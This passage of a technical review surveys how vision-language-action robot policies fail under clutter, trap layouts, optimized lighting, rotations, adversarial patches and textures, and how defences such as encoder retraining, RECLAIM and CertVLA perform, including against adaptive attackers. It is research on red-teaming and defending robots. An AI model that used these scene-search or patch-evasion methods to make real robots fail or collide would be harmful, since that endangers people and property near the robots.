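|---|---|---|---|
| Clean scenes only | 47% | 38% | 34% |
| Clean scenes, plus real scenes with 8 distractors | 53% | 22% | 16% |
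| Clean scenes, plus real scenes at several levels of clutter | 65% | 27% | 14% |
| Clean scenes, plus NICE edits of the 8-distractor scenes | 64% | 15% | 10% |

Training on the edited images worked about as well as training on the broader set of real demonstrations and led to fewer collisions. The edited images did not vary the target's position, which may be why the NICE version succeeded in only 67% of picking trials, compared with 80% for the version trained on the broader set.

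NICE does not rearrange objects either. Pakdamansavoji and colleagues leave that to future work, because a recorded movement may not suit a changed layout. Their edits teach the policy to keep the same action when the surroundings look different. This helps avoid confusion but could be wrong for a trap, where the policy needs to act differently. Neither paper tests a NICE-trained policy on traps.

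Training a policy on new layouts requires demonstrations of new movements. *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) used a motion planner to generate them for simulated scenes with obstacles in the space that the arm normally moves through. On 12 tasks, π0.5 trained only on clean scenes succeeded in 71% of clean trials and 24% of cluttered ones. When trained on the same number of demonstrations, all from cluttered scenes, it succeeded in 67% of clean trials and 55% of cluttered ones. Much of the loss from clutter was therefore due to gaps in the training data. However, the policy trained on clutter still completed only 38% of cluttered trials without a significant collision.

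*EnvTrap* adds a separate vision-language model that predicts the outcome of each action and blocks dangerous ones. Zehao Liu and colleagues trained this model on labelled examples of safe and dangerous actions. On the real robots, it reduced the accident rate in trap scenes from 82% to 20%, with almost no change in the success rate in safe scenes. On two simulated hazards that were not in its training data, it reduced accidents from 84% to 24%, but success in safe scenes also fell, from 63% to 56%.

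### From chance clutter to a worst case

Tests with random clutter measure the average harm over many layouts chosen without regard to the policy, whereas an attacker needs only one damaging layout. *LIBERO-VPro* has the closest comparison so far, varying how the distractor related to the target or the robot's usual movement. Each figure comes from about 400 simulated trials, and the second row gives the range over four kinds of resemblance.

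| Distractor | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT | FastWAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| Shares the target's category, colour, shape or use | 88–94% | 80–93% | 92–95% |
| Stands at the target's usual place | 22% | 4% | 5% |
| Blocks the usual path of the movement | 36% | 32% | 39% |

A distractor that resembled the target lowered π0.5's success rate by at most 9 percentage points, while one at the target's usual place lowered it by 75. The same pattern appeared on a real Franka arm, where π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 20 trials over two tasks normally and in 1 of 20 with a distractor at the target's usual place.

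However, the usual-place test also requires moving the target. As in *LIBERO-PRO*, the policy may reach for the old location anyway, so the new object may not be the main cause of failure. Moving the target and leaving its old place empty would settle this. The blocked-path result avoids that problem, but it doesn't separate any visual confusion from the effect of the physical obstacle.

A distractor's resemblance to the target can matter much more when objects have few distinguishing features. In *WorldAug*, Kabir, He and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 to pick up coloured blocks on a real robot. The policy succeeded in 78% of trials with six distractors that shared the target's shape but not its colour, and in 21% with six that shared its colour but not its shape. The harm from clutter can therefore depend heavily on which objects are present, even when their number is fixed.

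*EnvTrap* shows a larger gap, with accident rates 79 to 93 points higher in trap scenes than in null-trap scenes. But the team checked that the usual action would be harmless in the null-trap scenes, whereas random placement would occasionally create a trap. The paper defines a baseline with randomly placed objects, which would allow a direct comparison, but its results tables give no accident rate for it.

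None of these layouts is known to be the worst possible for a particular policy. People designed the distractor types and traps in advance, so an attacker who searches for a given policy's weaknesses might find more harmful layouts. A low average failure rate offers limited protection against such a search. If a policy fails in 5% of random layouts, an attacker who tries 60 of them in a simulator has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The attacker would then have to repeat the trial to check that the layout, rather than chance, caused the failure.

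## Automated search for the worst scene

The difference between average and worst-case harm applies to more than clutter. If *f*(*s*) is the probability that the robot fails in scene *s*, random testing and a search for the most harmful scene aim at different numbers:

$$\text{average case: } \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\left[f(s)\right], \qquad \text{worst case: } \max_{s\in S} f(s)$$

The average depends on *D*, which describes how often each scene comes up. The worst case depends only on *S*, the set of scenes the tester allows, and not on how rare the worst scene is. More random trials make the estimate of the average more precise, but a search gives only a lower bound on the worst case because it may have missed a more harmful scene.

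### What a gradient would require

The repainting attacks needed gradients only with respect to an object's colours, and a second renderer supplied them. A gradient of the robot's failure with respect to a lamp's position would also have to pass through every later movement and contact, and ordinary simulators don't supply one. The outcome is also either success or failure, and a tiny change in the lamp's position usually doesn't change it.

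Agarwal and Chinchali (2022), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control*, got round this with a robot in which every stage has a gradient. One network compresses the camera image and another plans a series of waypoints. A model-predictive controller, which calculates the cheapest movements over the next few steps, then follows the waypoints. To change the scene, they used one more network, a decoder that draws the camera image from a short list of numbers *v*. The program replaces *v* with a new list $\bar v$ that lowers the loss

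$$L = -J(\bar v) + \kappa\left\|v-\bar v\right\|^2$$

where *J* is the controller's cost and κ sets how close the new scene has to stay to the original.

In a robosuite task, an arm had to pick up a blue ball while avoiding red boxes. Agarwal and Chinchali's search moved the boxes around the ball and shrank the ball. After retraining on such scenes, the controller's cost in unfamiliar scenes with larger boxes was 29.1% lower than after training with random changes in brightness, contrast and blur. The paper's headline improvement of 36.2% comes from a simulated aircraft following a runway at night. For that test, they first had to train the decoder on night images so that it could generate night scenes. When the search moved obstacles, they also needed a separate planner to compute new waypoints for training.

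The controller's cost function used simplified, linear equations of motion, so the gradient could be computed without differentiating through a grasp. A VLA has no such controller, and its failures may appear only after hundreds of steps of contact with objects.

### The scene parameters in *Eva-VLA*

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, treat the policy and the simulator as a black box: they put in a scene and observe the run that follows. They released the work in September 2025 and later revised it. It searches LIBERO scenes for three kinds of variation, one at a time:

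- **Object rotation** has three angles, which can put an important object in any orientation, such as a cup lying on its side.
- **Light** has four numbers, for the centre (*x*, *y*), radius *r* and strength *I* of a bright spot. At a point *z*, its brightness is $I\exp\left(-\|z-(x,y)\|^2/2r^2\right)$.
- **Patch offset** has two numbers, which give the position of a picture on the table's surface.

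The paper uses the term "adversarial patch" for an ordinary image, such as a barcode or a QR code. The search optimizes only the image's position, not its pattern.

### One round of CMA-ES

The search uses the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), which Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, explains in detail. It keeps a cloud of likely candidates, described by a centre *m*, an overall width σ and a matrix *C* that gives the cloud's shape. Each round has five steps:

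1. Draw several candidates at random from the cloud.
2. Test each one and give it a score.
3. Rank the candidates and keep the best few.
4. Move the centre to a weighted average of the ones kept, with more weight on the best.
5. Stretch the cloud in the directions where those candidates lay.

If $x_i$ is the candidate ranked *i*-th and $w_i$ is its weight, steps 4 and 5 are

$$m' = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad C' = (1-c)\,C + c\sum_i w_i\, y_i y_i^{\mathsf T}, \qquad y_i = \frac{x_i-m}{\sigma}$$

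The learning rate *c* sets how quickly the cloud changes shape.

In this example of one round, which uses invented numbers, the search for a harmful patch offset starts at the middle of the table with a circular cloud and σ = 10 cm.

| Offset in cm | Score (higher is more harmful) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| (18, 12) | 9 | 2/3 |
| (12, 6) | 7 | 1/3 |
| (−10, 4) | 3 | 0 |
| (2, −14) | 1 | 0 |

The centre moves from (0, 0) to (16, 10). With *c* = 0.5, the new shape is

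$$C' = \begin{bmatrix} 1.82 & 0.84\\ 0.84 & 1.04\end{bmatrix}$$

If σ stays the same, the next candidates will spread by about 15 cm along a line roughly from the old centre to the new one, and by about 7 cm across it. The full algorithm also adjusts σ and keeps a record of earlier moves, so that several moves in the same direction increase the spread in that direction further.

Only the ranking of the scores matters, so a top score of 900 instead of 9 would have produced the same cloud. Hansen does not aim to find the global optimum, which he considers often neither feasible nor relevant in practice.

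### Why candidates need full runs

Hanqing Liu and colleagues test ten candidates per round for 50 rounds, or 500 in all. The score for each is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\left(A^{i}_{\text{clean}},A^{i}_{\text{adv}}\right) + \lambda\,\mathbb{I}_{\text{fail}}$$

The first term grows as the policy's actions differ more from those in a normal run. The second adds a large bonus λ if the robot fails the task, so the program has to run each candidate to the end.

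Scoring the action error on recorded images would be much faster, because the robot wouldn't have to move. But a large action error need not lead to failure, since the policy may correct its course or complete the task in another way. Rotation makes the problem worse because a cup turned on its side, for example, calls for a different grasp, so even a policy that adapts correctly will produce different actions from those in the normal run. Without the bonus, the search might favour scenes that the robot handles well.

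CMA-ES uses only the ranking, so a large enough λ puts every failed run above every successful one. The action term then ranks the runs within each group. This gives the search a direction even in a round where all ten candidates succeed, whereas a score based only on failure would rate them all the same.

The outcome of a full run depends partly on chance, so the scenes that appear most harmful need repeat trials. If a policy normally fails 4% of the time, testing it on 500 scenes once each would produce about 20 failures even if none of the scenes did any harm. Hanqing Liu and colleagues report failure rates from 50 trials per task.

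### Failure rates with random and optimized variation

These are average failure rates over the four LIBERO groups. The first figure in each pair is for random parameters and the second is for parameters found by the search. UniVLA is a VLA trained partly on internet videos.

| Policy | Normal scene | Object rotation | Light | Patch offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 56% → 83% | 38% → 63% | 33% → 71% |
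| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 42% → 68% | 26% → 48% | 21% → 56% |
| UniVLA | 7.3% | 49.5% → 88% | 12.5% → 34.5% | 14.3% → 63.8% |
| π0.5 | 4% | 35% → 86% | 5% → 12% | 12% → 46% |

The paper's abstract gives a failure rate of over 90% for OpenVLA on the Long tasks. OpenVLA fails 46.3% of those tasks in normal scenes and 77% when the objects are randomly rotated.

Changes in lighting did little harm to π0.5, both here and in the *RoboLab* tests. The 12% is still only a lower bound, because the searches tested one kind of variation at a time, and a combined search over all nine parameters might find a worse scene.

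On the Spatial tasks, π0.5 failed 17% of trials with an ordinary picture at a random place on the table and 75% with one at the place the search had found. The random-patch controls in earlier sections can therefore greatly underestimate the harm from an unoptimized patch if they test it in only one place.

The random figure is an average, while the optimized figure comes from a search through 500 candidates, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much CMA-ES helps. The worst of 500 random scenes would also be much worse than the average one. Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a more useful comparison in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, which searches for object shapes that make a robot fail. Random deformations reduced grasping success by 65.1% relative to the original shapes, and the guided search reduced it by 76.3%.

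The harmful scenes in *Eva-VLA* seem to be concentrated in a small region. For π0.5 on the Spatial tasks, widening the final distribution of object rotations tenfold cut the failure rate from 98% to 18%, the same rate as with random rotations.

### Scenes that no robot could handle

Object rotation produced the highest failure rates, but they are the hardest to interpret. Some orientations may leave the gripper nothing to hold, and failures in those cases aren't evidence about the policy's vision. Retraining provides a partial check. When Hanqing Liu and colleagues trained π0.5 on scenes from their search, its failure rate with rotated objects fell from 85.8% to 56.8%. If both versions were tested on the same scenes, at least some of the original failures were avoidable.

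Goel and colleagues give clearer evidence from a real robot. They 3D-printed two deformed plugs found by their search and ran 40 trials with each. A policy that inserted the original plug in 90% of trials succeeded in only 22.5% and 55% with the new ones. After retraining in simulation, it succeeded in 90% and 82.5%, so both plugs could be inserted. The test shows that a worst case found by search can carry over to a real robot, but the policy used measured positions instead of camera images, so the result may not hold for visual worst cases.

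A search can also try to exclude impossible scenes from the start. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varies 25 parameters, including the positions of objects, the camera and the light. If the changed scene no longer matches the instruction, for example because a bowl has moved away from the plate it should be next to, a program moves the objects back just far enough to match it again. The policy then tries each scene four times, and a scene scores zero if the policy fails every time.

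This zero-score rule also discards scenes that are possible but always defeat the policy being tested, so it would hide those weaknesses. In a separate test, Shihan Zhao and colleagues drew about 800 scenes evenly from the whole allowed range. π0-FAST failed so consistently that it had mixed results in none of them, while π0.5 had mixed results in about 179. Both sets of scenes came from the same distribution, so many of the scenes that π0-FAST failed must have been possible.

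In their experiments, plain CMA-ES optimized only for failure and tended to settle on a few similar scenes. With the same budget of 3,200 runs, a version that also rewarded variety found more scenes in which π0.5 sometimes failed.

The robot's own path can guide a search for a particular accident. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a hazardous or fragile object in a simulated scene and, to cause a collision, repeatedly moves it towards the point where the gripper came closest. It also checks that the original task remains possible. Within ten rounds, the chosen accident occurred in 64.9% of trials with OpenVLA and 95.5% with π0.5, the more capable policy. The more capable policy was also more vulnerable to the traps in *EnvTrap*.

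### Predicting failures from edited images

All these searches need a simulator that can run the policy hundreds of times. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, presents RoboART, which predicts failures without running the robot in the changed scenes. RoboART isn't a search in the same sense, because people choose the changes in advance. The team chose twelve: three colours of light, three colours of table, four distracting objects, a person near the table and a different table height.

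For each change, the program takes 100 images from the start of ordinary runs and gives them to an image-editing model with a written request, such as adding a person close to the table. The editing model makes four versions of each image. A vision-language model picks the one that best fits the request, or rejects all four.

An anomaly detector then compares the policy's internal features for each edited image with its features for ordinary images. The anomaly score *a* is the average cosine distance to the few most similar ordinary images. The program sets a threshold τ so that the share of ordinary images above it matches the policy's ordinary failure rate, and predicts

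$$\text{success rate} \approx 1 - \frac{\text{number of edited images with } a > \tau}{\text{number of edited images}}$$

Suppose a policy normally succeeds 65% of the time. The threshold is then set so that 35% of ordinary images fall above it. If 80 of 100 images edited to show blue light fall above it, the predicted success rate under blue light is 20%. The share of images with unusual features may not match the actual failure rate, so the team had to test the predictions on a real robot.

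The experiments included more than 500 grasping trials with two diffusion policies, with at least 20 trials for each combination of policy and change. One was a standard diffusion policy, and the other could also hand longer movements to a motion planner.

| | Policy with planner | Standard diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted success rate | 10 points | 19 points |
| Rank correlation between predicted and real success | 0.8 | 0.7 |

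A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the method put all twelve changes in the right order. The method correctly predicted, for example, that a different table height would harm the first policy far more than a person standing nearby would. Changing the height by a few centimetres cut success from about 65% to about 10%.

Majumdar and colleagues describe even the 19-point error as roughly within the noise of 20 trials. That is somewhat generous, since chance alone would put a success rate measured over 20 trials off by an average of at most about 9 points. The 10-point error is close to that figure, but the 19-point error is about twice it.

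The edited images have visible flaws. Changing the colour of the light does not change the shadows, and the program edits the overhead and wrist images separately, so an added object may differ in shape between them. But when the team used real images of the changed scenes, the errors were no smaller, at 20 and 21 points. Unrealistic editing is probably not the main source of error, although this test had only about 20 images per change. The detector uses images from only the start of each run, so it cannot detect a problem that appears once the arm moves. It also cannot detect a change that no camera shows, such as a heavier object.

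The predictions can also show where to collect more training data. For the policy with the planner, RoboART predicted the worst results under blue light, with a blue table and at the changed table height. The team recorded about 100 demonstrations in each of these conditions, which took roughly an hour per condition, and continued training the policy on a mix of old and new data. Success rose two- to sevenfold in these three conditions. It also rose two- to fivefold under the other colours of light and table, for which the team had collected no new data. They did not compare this with 300 new demonstrations from randomly chosen conditions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing the worst conditions rather than from having more varied data.

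## Defences against patches and textures

RoboART's developers could retrain their policy because they knew which conditions to prepare for, such as blue light or a different table height, but a defender doesn't know a patch's pattern in advance. Some defences train the network on many patterns, some look for the patch and neutralise it while the robot works, and one uses masks to prove that the patch had little influence on the robot's actions.

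### Training the image encoder on patches

In October 2025, Xu and colleagues proposed a defence alongside EDPA, their attack on image embeddings. It retrains only OpenVLA's image encoder. If $E_0$ is the original encoder, *E* the retrained one, *x* a clean image and *x*′ the same image with a patch, training lowers

$$\tfrac12\left\|E(x)-E_0(x)\right\|^2+\tfrac12\left\|E(x')-E_0(x)\right\|^2$$

The first term keeps the features of clean images unchanged. The second trains the encoder to produce those same features even when a patch is present. The rest of OpenVLA needs no retraining because it still receives familiar features. The program varies the patterns by training on every intermediate patch that EDPA produces and restarting from random noise every 1,000 rounds.

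These are average failure rates over the four LIBERO groups:

| Patch | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 27% |
| Random noise | 47% | 27% |
| UPA | 97% | 61% |
| EDPA | 100% | 66% |
| UADA | 97% | 78% |

Retraining removed all the harm from random noise and barely reduced performance on clean tasks, but optimized patches still caused most tasks to fail. Longer tasks benefited least. EDPA patches made the retrained model fail 39% of Spatial tasks and 91% of Long tasks.

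A patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 colour values, so training can cover only a tiny share of the possible patterns, and a different attack may produce patterns unlike any in the training set. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AGSD, a patch that draws attention from the part of the network that produces the actions, and it made the retrained model fail 97% of tasks. The team was promoting a rival defence. Its figures for the older patches are identical to Xu and colleagues' own, so only the AGSD result is new evidence.

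Their rival defence, SARF, also retrains the encoder, but it adds a term that keeps the part of the model that produces actions attending to the same places as in the clean image. A third term preserves how the features of task-relevant places relate to each other. OpenVLA's failure rate was 23.5% without a patch, almost the same as before retraining, and 28.6% with AGSD. Most of the protection came from the attention term. Without it, AGSD made 87.5% of Spatial tasks fail, compared with 17% for the full method. *VLAGuard* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) reports similar gains from an extended version, but the two papers share authors and many identical figures, so the second is not independent confirmation.

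When a patch hides an object, this kind of training requires the encoder to produce features for something that isn't visible in the image. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such examples could make the encoder worse.

### Cleaning the image while the robot works

The simplest way to clean an image is to compress or blur all of it. *Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) reports that this gave only limited protection against Xiaofei Wang and colleagues' patches. Heavier blurring would also remove detail that the robot needs, so it is better to find the patch and edit only that area.

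Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, do this for OpenVLA without retraining it. Every 20 control steps, their program searches for a patch:

1. It maps which parts of the image have held the encoder's attention steadily over time.
2. It calculates from the joint positions where the arm and gripper appear in the image, and lowers the map's values there, because the policy normally attends to them. Up to five of the strongest remaining regions become suspects.
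3. It tries nine edits on each suspect region, such as greying it out, blurring it or filling it in from its surroundings.
4. It runs the policy on each edited image and measures how much attention leaves the region.
5. It applies the edit with the best score, or leaves the image alone if no edit qualifies.

The score is

$$J = \frac{m_0-m}{m_0}+0.3\,\frac{\Delta H}{s+|\Delta H|}$$

Here $m_0$ and *m* are the shares of attention the region receives before and after the edit. Δ*H* measures how much more certain the policy becomes about its next action, and *s* is a constant set using normal images. If an edit cuts a region's share from 30% to 6%, the first term is 0.8. The second term can add or subtract at most 0.3.

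Erasing the bowl would also free attention, so a high score doesn't prove that the region contained a patch. As a safeguard, the program makes a second kind of edit to the same region, which must leave attention over the rest of the image nearly unchanged. This safeguard is indirect because the program never checks whether it has erased something the task needs.

The chosen edit normally stays in place until the next search, and the program retests recent edits alongside new ones. When Zhu and colleagues removed this persistence and searched afresh at every step, the edits overlapped the patch much less, and success under attack fell from 53% to 4%.

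The main test used UADA patches pasted over the background, with 60 attacked trials and 20 clean trials per task group. The table gives success rates:

| Task group | No patch | No patch, RECLAIM | UADA patch | UADA patch, RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 80% | 85% | 0% | 70.0% |
| Goal | 60% | 70% | 0% | 65.0% |
| Spatial | 85% | 85% | 0% | 38.3% |
| Long | 50% | 30% | 0% | 38.3% |
| All | 68.8% | 67.5% | 0% | 52.9% |

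The undefended policy succeeded in 69.6% of trials when the patch's pixels were randomly shuffled. The optimized pattern therefore caused the whole drop to zero.

Of the four task groups, RECLAIM helped most on Object tasks, where it raised the success rate from 0% to 70.0%. On Long tasks, it seems to lower the success rate when there is no attack. With no patch, successes fell only from 10 to 6 out of 20, which could be chance, but there were also 15 fewer successes in 60 trials with the shuffled patch and 15 fewer in 60 with a plain grey square.

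The paper's abstract also states that RECLAIM "succeeds in at least one rollout on 95%" of the tasks. Each task had six attacked trials, and one success was enough for it to count. If the robot succeeds with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of at least one success in six is

$$1-(1-p)^6$$

For *p* = 0.4, this is 95%, so a robot that failed 60% of the time on every task would be expected to reach the same figure. That figure also can't be compared with the 85% reported for clean trials, because each task had only two clean trials.

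RECLAIM takes an average of 0.55 seconds per control step, about twice as long as the policy alone. The delay is uneven, because each search takes 5.9 seconds. A simulator can pause during a search, but a real arm would have to wait or carry on with an outdated edit. On a second VLA, NORA, UADA cut the success rate from 61% to 37%, and RECLAIM raised it only to 40%.

Horiba and colleagues edit the policy's internal signals instead of the image. They found an internal feature that becomes active when a patch is in view, and subtract it whenever a detector finds a patch. In trials where the patch appeared ten times, this raised π0.5's success rate from 26.0% to 32.4%. Subtracting the feature all the time lowered the success rate in patch-free trials from 54.4% to 35.2%, so this small gain depends on a reliable detector.

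### Comparing the camera with the joint sensors

A patch can change the camera image, but it can't change the readings of the sensors in the robot's joints. Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, use these readings to calculate where the robot should appear in the image. They then compare this area with the places where the encoder's features resemble a robot. If $\pi_k$ is image part *k*'s share of the total resemblance and $d_k$ is its distance from the area where the robot should be, the mismatch is

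$$D=\sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k d_k^2}$$

If a patch 80 pixels away accounts for a quarter of the resemblance, *D* is 40 pixels. When *D* exceeds a threshold, the program blocks attention to the parts of the image that contribute most to *D*.

The idea builds on the earlier observation that optimized patches look like robot arms. Jiahao Wang and colleagues tested the connection by adding a picture of a second, ordinary-looking arm to the scene. OpenVLA's average success rate fell from 68% to 4%, and π0's from 92% to 45%. This supports Xu and colleagues' suggestion that the encoder relies too heavily on the appearance of robot arms. It also shows that an ordinary picture of an arm can reduce OpenVLA's success rate almost as much as an optimized pattern.

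Against this picture and seven kinds of patch, the defence raised OpenVLA's success rate from at most 10% to 58–75% on three task groups and to 40–51% on Long tasks. Success without an attack stayed within three percentage points of its original level in every group.

A second camera might also help by supplying a view without the patch. Xu and colleagues suggest this because OpenVLA-OFT and π0, which have wrist cameras, withstood EDPA better than OpenVLA did, though they note that the models differ in other ways. An undisturbed second view is not enough by itself, since *DRIFT* made π0 fail almost completely by attacking only the wrist camera's view.

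### Guaranteed limits on a patch's influence

A defence that works on every patch tested so far can still fail against a new pattern. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, August 2026) instead proves a guarantee that holds for any pattern of limited size. It adapts PatchCleanser, which defends image classifiers by masking parts of the image.

The masks overlap so that at least one of them completely hides the patch, wherever it is. If the masks are *M* pixels wide and start every *s* pixels, this works for any patch that fits in a square with sides of

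$$P = M-s+1$$

pixels. The defender doesn't know which mask hides the patch, so PatchCleanser tries them in pairs. If a clean photograph gets the right label under every pair, no patch within the size limit can change the final label.

Labels either match or differ, but a robot's movements nearly always change a little when a mask covers part of the image. CertVLA therefore replaces "the same label" with "a similar enough action chunk". On clean trials, it measures how much adding mask *j* to mask *i* normally changes the actions, and takes the 95th percentile as the scale $Q_{ij}$. It then sets one overall tolerance τ. At each prediction, the program does the following:

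1. It covers the image with mask *i* and predicts a chunk $A_i$.
2. It adds each mask *j* in turn and predicts another chunk, $A_{ij}$.
3. If the difference between $A_{ij}$ and $A_i$ is at most $\tau Q_{ij}$ for every *j*, it executes $A_i$ and marks it as certified.
4. Otherwise it moves on to the next *i*. If none passes, it executes the best candidate without a certificate.

One of the second masks must hide the whole patch, so the chunk predicted with that mask is the same as it would be without an attack. $A_i$ is close to all the second-mask predictions, including this one.

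The guarantee covers the part of each action chunk that the robot executes before its next prediction. A trial counts as certified if every prediction in it passes. Certification guarantees task success only if the robot always completes the task when each chunk it executes is close enough to a patch-free prediction. The certificate does not verify this assumption.

The attacker may use any pattern and move it between predictions, but it must be a single connected region that fits within the size limit in each camera's image. When Hui Lu and colleagues varied the number of masks, they set the limit at a 38-pixel square, which covers 2.9% of a 224-by-224-pixel image. Many patches against OpenVLA cover 5%. Two separate stickers in one view or the large sheet used in OAPA would violate the assumption. The program cannot measure the patch's size, so it may still mark a trial as certified when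 the guarantee doesn't apply.

The size limit matters most for textures. In the earlier camera example, an object 10 cm wide spans 80 pixels at 25 cm, so a repainted bowl could easily exceed 38 pixels in a wrist camera's view.

In simulation, the defended policies did well against both patches and textures. "Certified" here means that the robot completed the task and every prediction passed.

| Policy | Patch, success | Patch, certified | Texture, success | Texture, certified |
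|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, retrained on masked images | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

These results are for attacked trials, so they don't show how much the masks reduce performance on clean tasks. The team set τ so that at least half of clean trials should pass every check. A looser tolerance would certify more trials but guarantee less about each one. The method also needs a lot of computation, since certifying one chunk with an 8-by-8 grid of masks takes at least 65 predictions.

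### From one prediction to a whole task

Suppose a task takes 50 predictions, and each has a 99% chance of passing, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 pass is

$$0.99^{50}\approx 61\%$$

A defence that protects 97% of individual predictions would protect every prediction in only 22% of trials. It can therefore look nearly perfect on single images and still leave most trials with at least one unprotected prediction, possibly during the grasp.

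Even if all 50 pass, the permitted errors can add up, as the 2 mm pushes did in the earlier drift example. Over 50 steps, those pushes moved the gripper 100 mm off course when the policy made no corrections, and up to 10 mm when it removed a fifth of the offset at each step.

CertVLA also compares each action with the one the policy would take from the robot's current position if there were no patch. If earlier errors have moved the arm to an unfamiliar position, this patch-free prediction may be wrong too.

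The tolerance can miss a serious error because it applies to the average difference over all the numbers in the executed actions. Eight actions of seven numbers each make 56 numbers. If the permitted average difference is 2% of the largest possible change, one number could be completely wrong, which might open the gripper, as long as the other 55 are correct.

### Adaptive attackers, textures and real robots

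An adaptive attacker knows the defence and optimizes a new attack to get past it. The table shows which defences have been tested against such an attacker, against a texture on a task object, or on a real robot. The last column gives success rates under attack, first without the defence and then with it.

| Defence | Adaptive attacker | Texture | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Only a new type of patch | No | 23% → 41% |
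| SARF | Yes | No | 23% → 65% |
| RECLAIM | No | No | No |
| *Detect and Suppress* | No | No | No |
| Joint-sensor check | Yes | No | 25% → 80% |
| CertVLA | Covered by the proof if certified | In simulation | 40% → 60% |

The first two real-robot results come from the same test by Jinquan Zhang and colleagues, which used a printed AGSD patch and 300 trials per condition. Without a patch, the undefended robot succeeded in 72% of trials. The joint-sensor check was tested in 20 trials per condition, enough to show a clear improvement. CertVLA was tested in only 10 per condition, and its rise from four successes to six could easily be chance. Only three of those six were certified. Jinquan Zhang and colleagues show a run with an unoptimized print, but none of the teams reports a success rate with such a print, so it is unclear how much of the harm came from having any unfamiliar object in view.

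In simulation, SARF has a 28.6% failure rate against patches re-optimized on the retrained model. But the attacker optimized them with the same attention-based loss that SARF is designed to resist. A new patch optimized directly on the actions would be a harder test.

Jiahao Wang and colleagues gave UADA a second aim, either to keep the robot's features normal or to keep *D* low. As they gave this aim more weight, the patches became harder to detect but less damaging, until they were about as harmful as random noise. This is good evidence that the defence blocks this kind of attack, although the test covered only OpenVLA on Spatial tasks. The team states that the defence doesn't cover attacks that mislead the policy about an object while leaving the robot's features intact, and a repainted bowl might be such an attack.

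An attacker who knows RECLAIM could optimize a patch to draw little attention, or place it next to the arm, where the program discounts attention. It is unclear whether such a patch would still stop the robot. If the target itself carries an adversarial texture, RECLAIM could erase the object that the robot has to grasp when it cleans the suspicious region.

CertVLA's proof covers adaptive attackers, but only for chunks that pass its checks. PatchCleanser can establish its guarantee on a clean photograph before any attack, while CertVLA runs its checks on images that may already contain the patch. An attacker could therefore try to make the masked predictions disagree, so that the robot falls back on an uncertified action. Stopping the robot whenever a check fails would prevent uncertified actions, but it would also let the attacker halt the robot.
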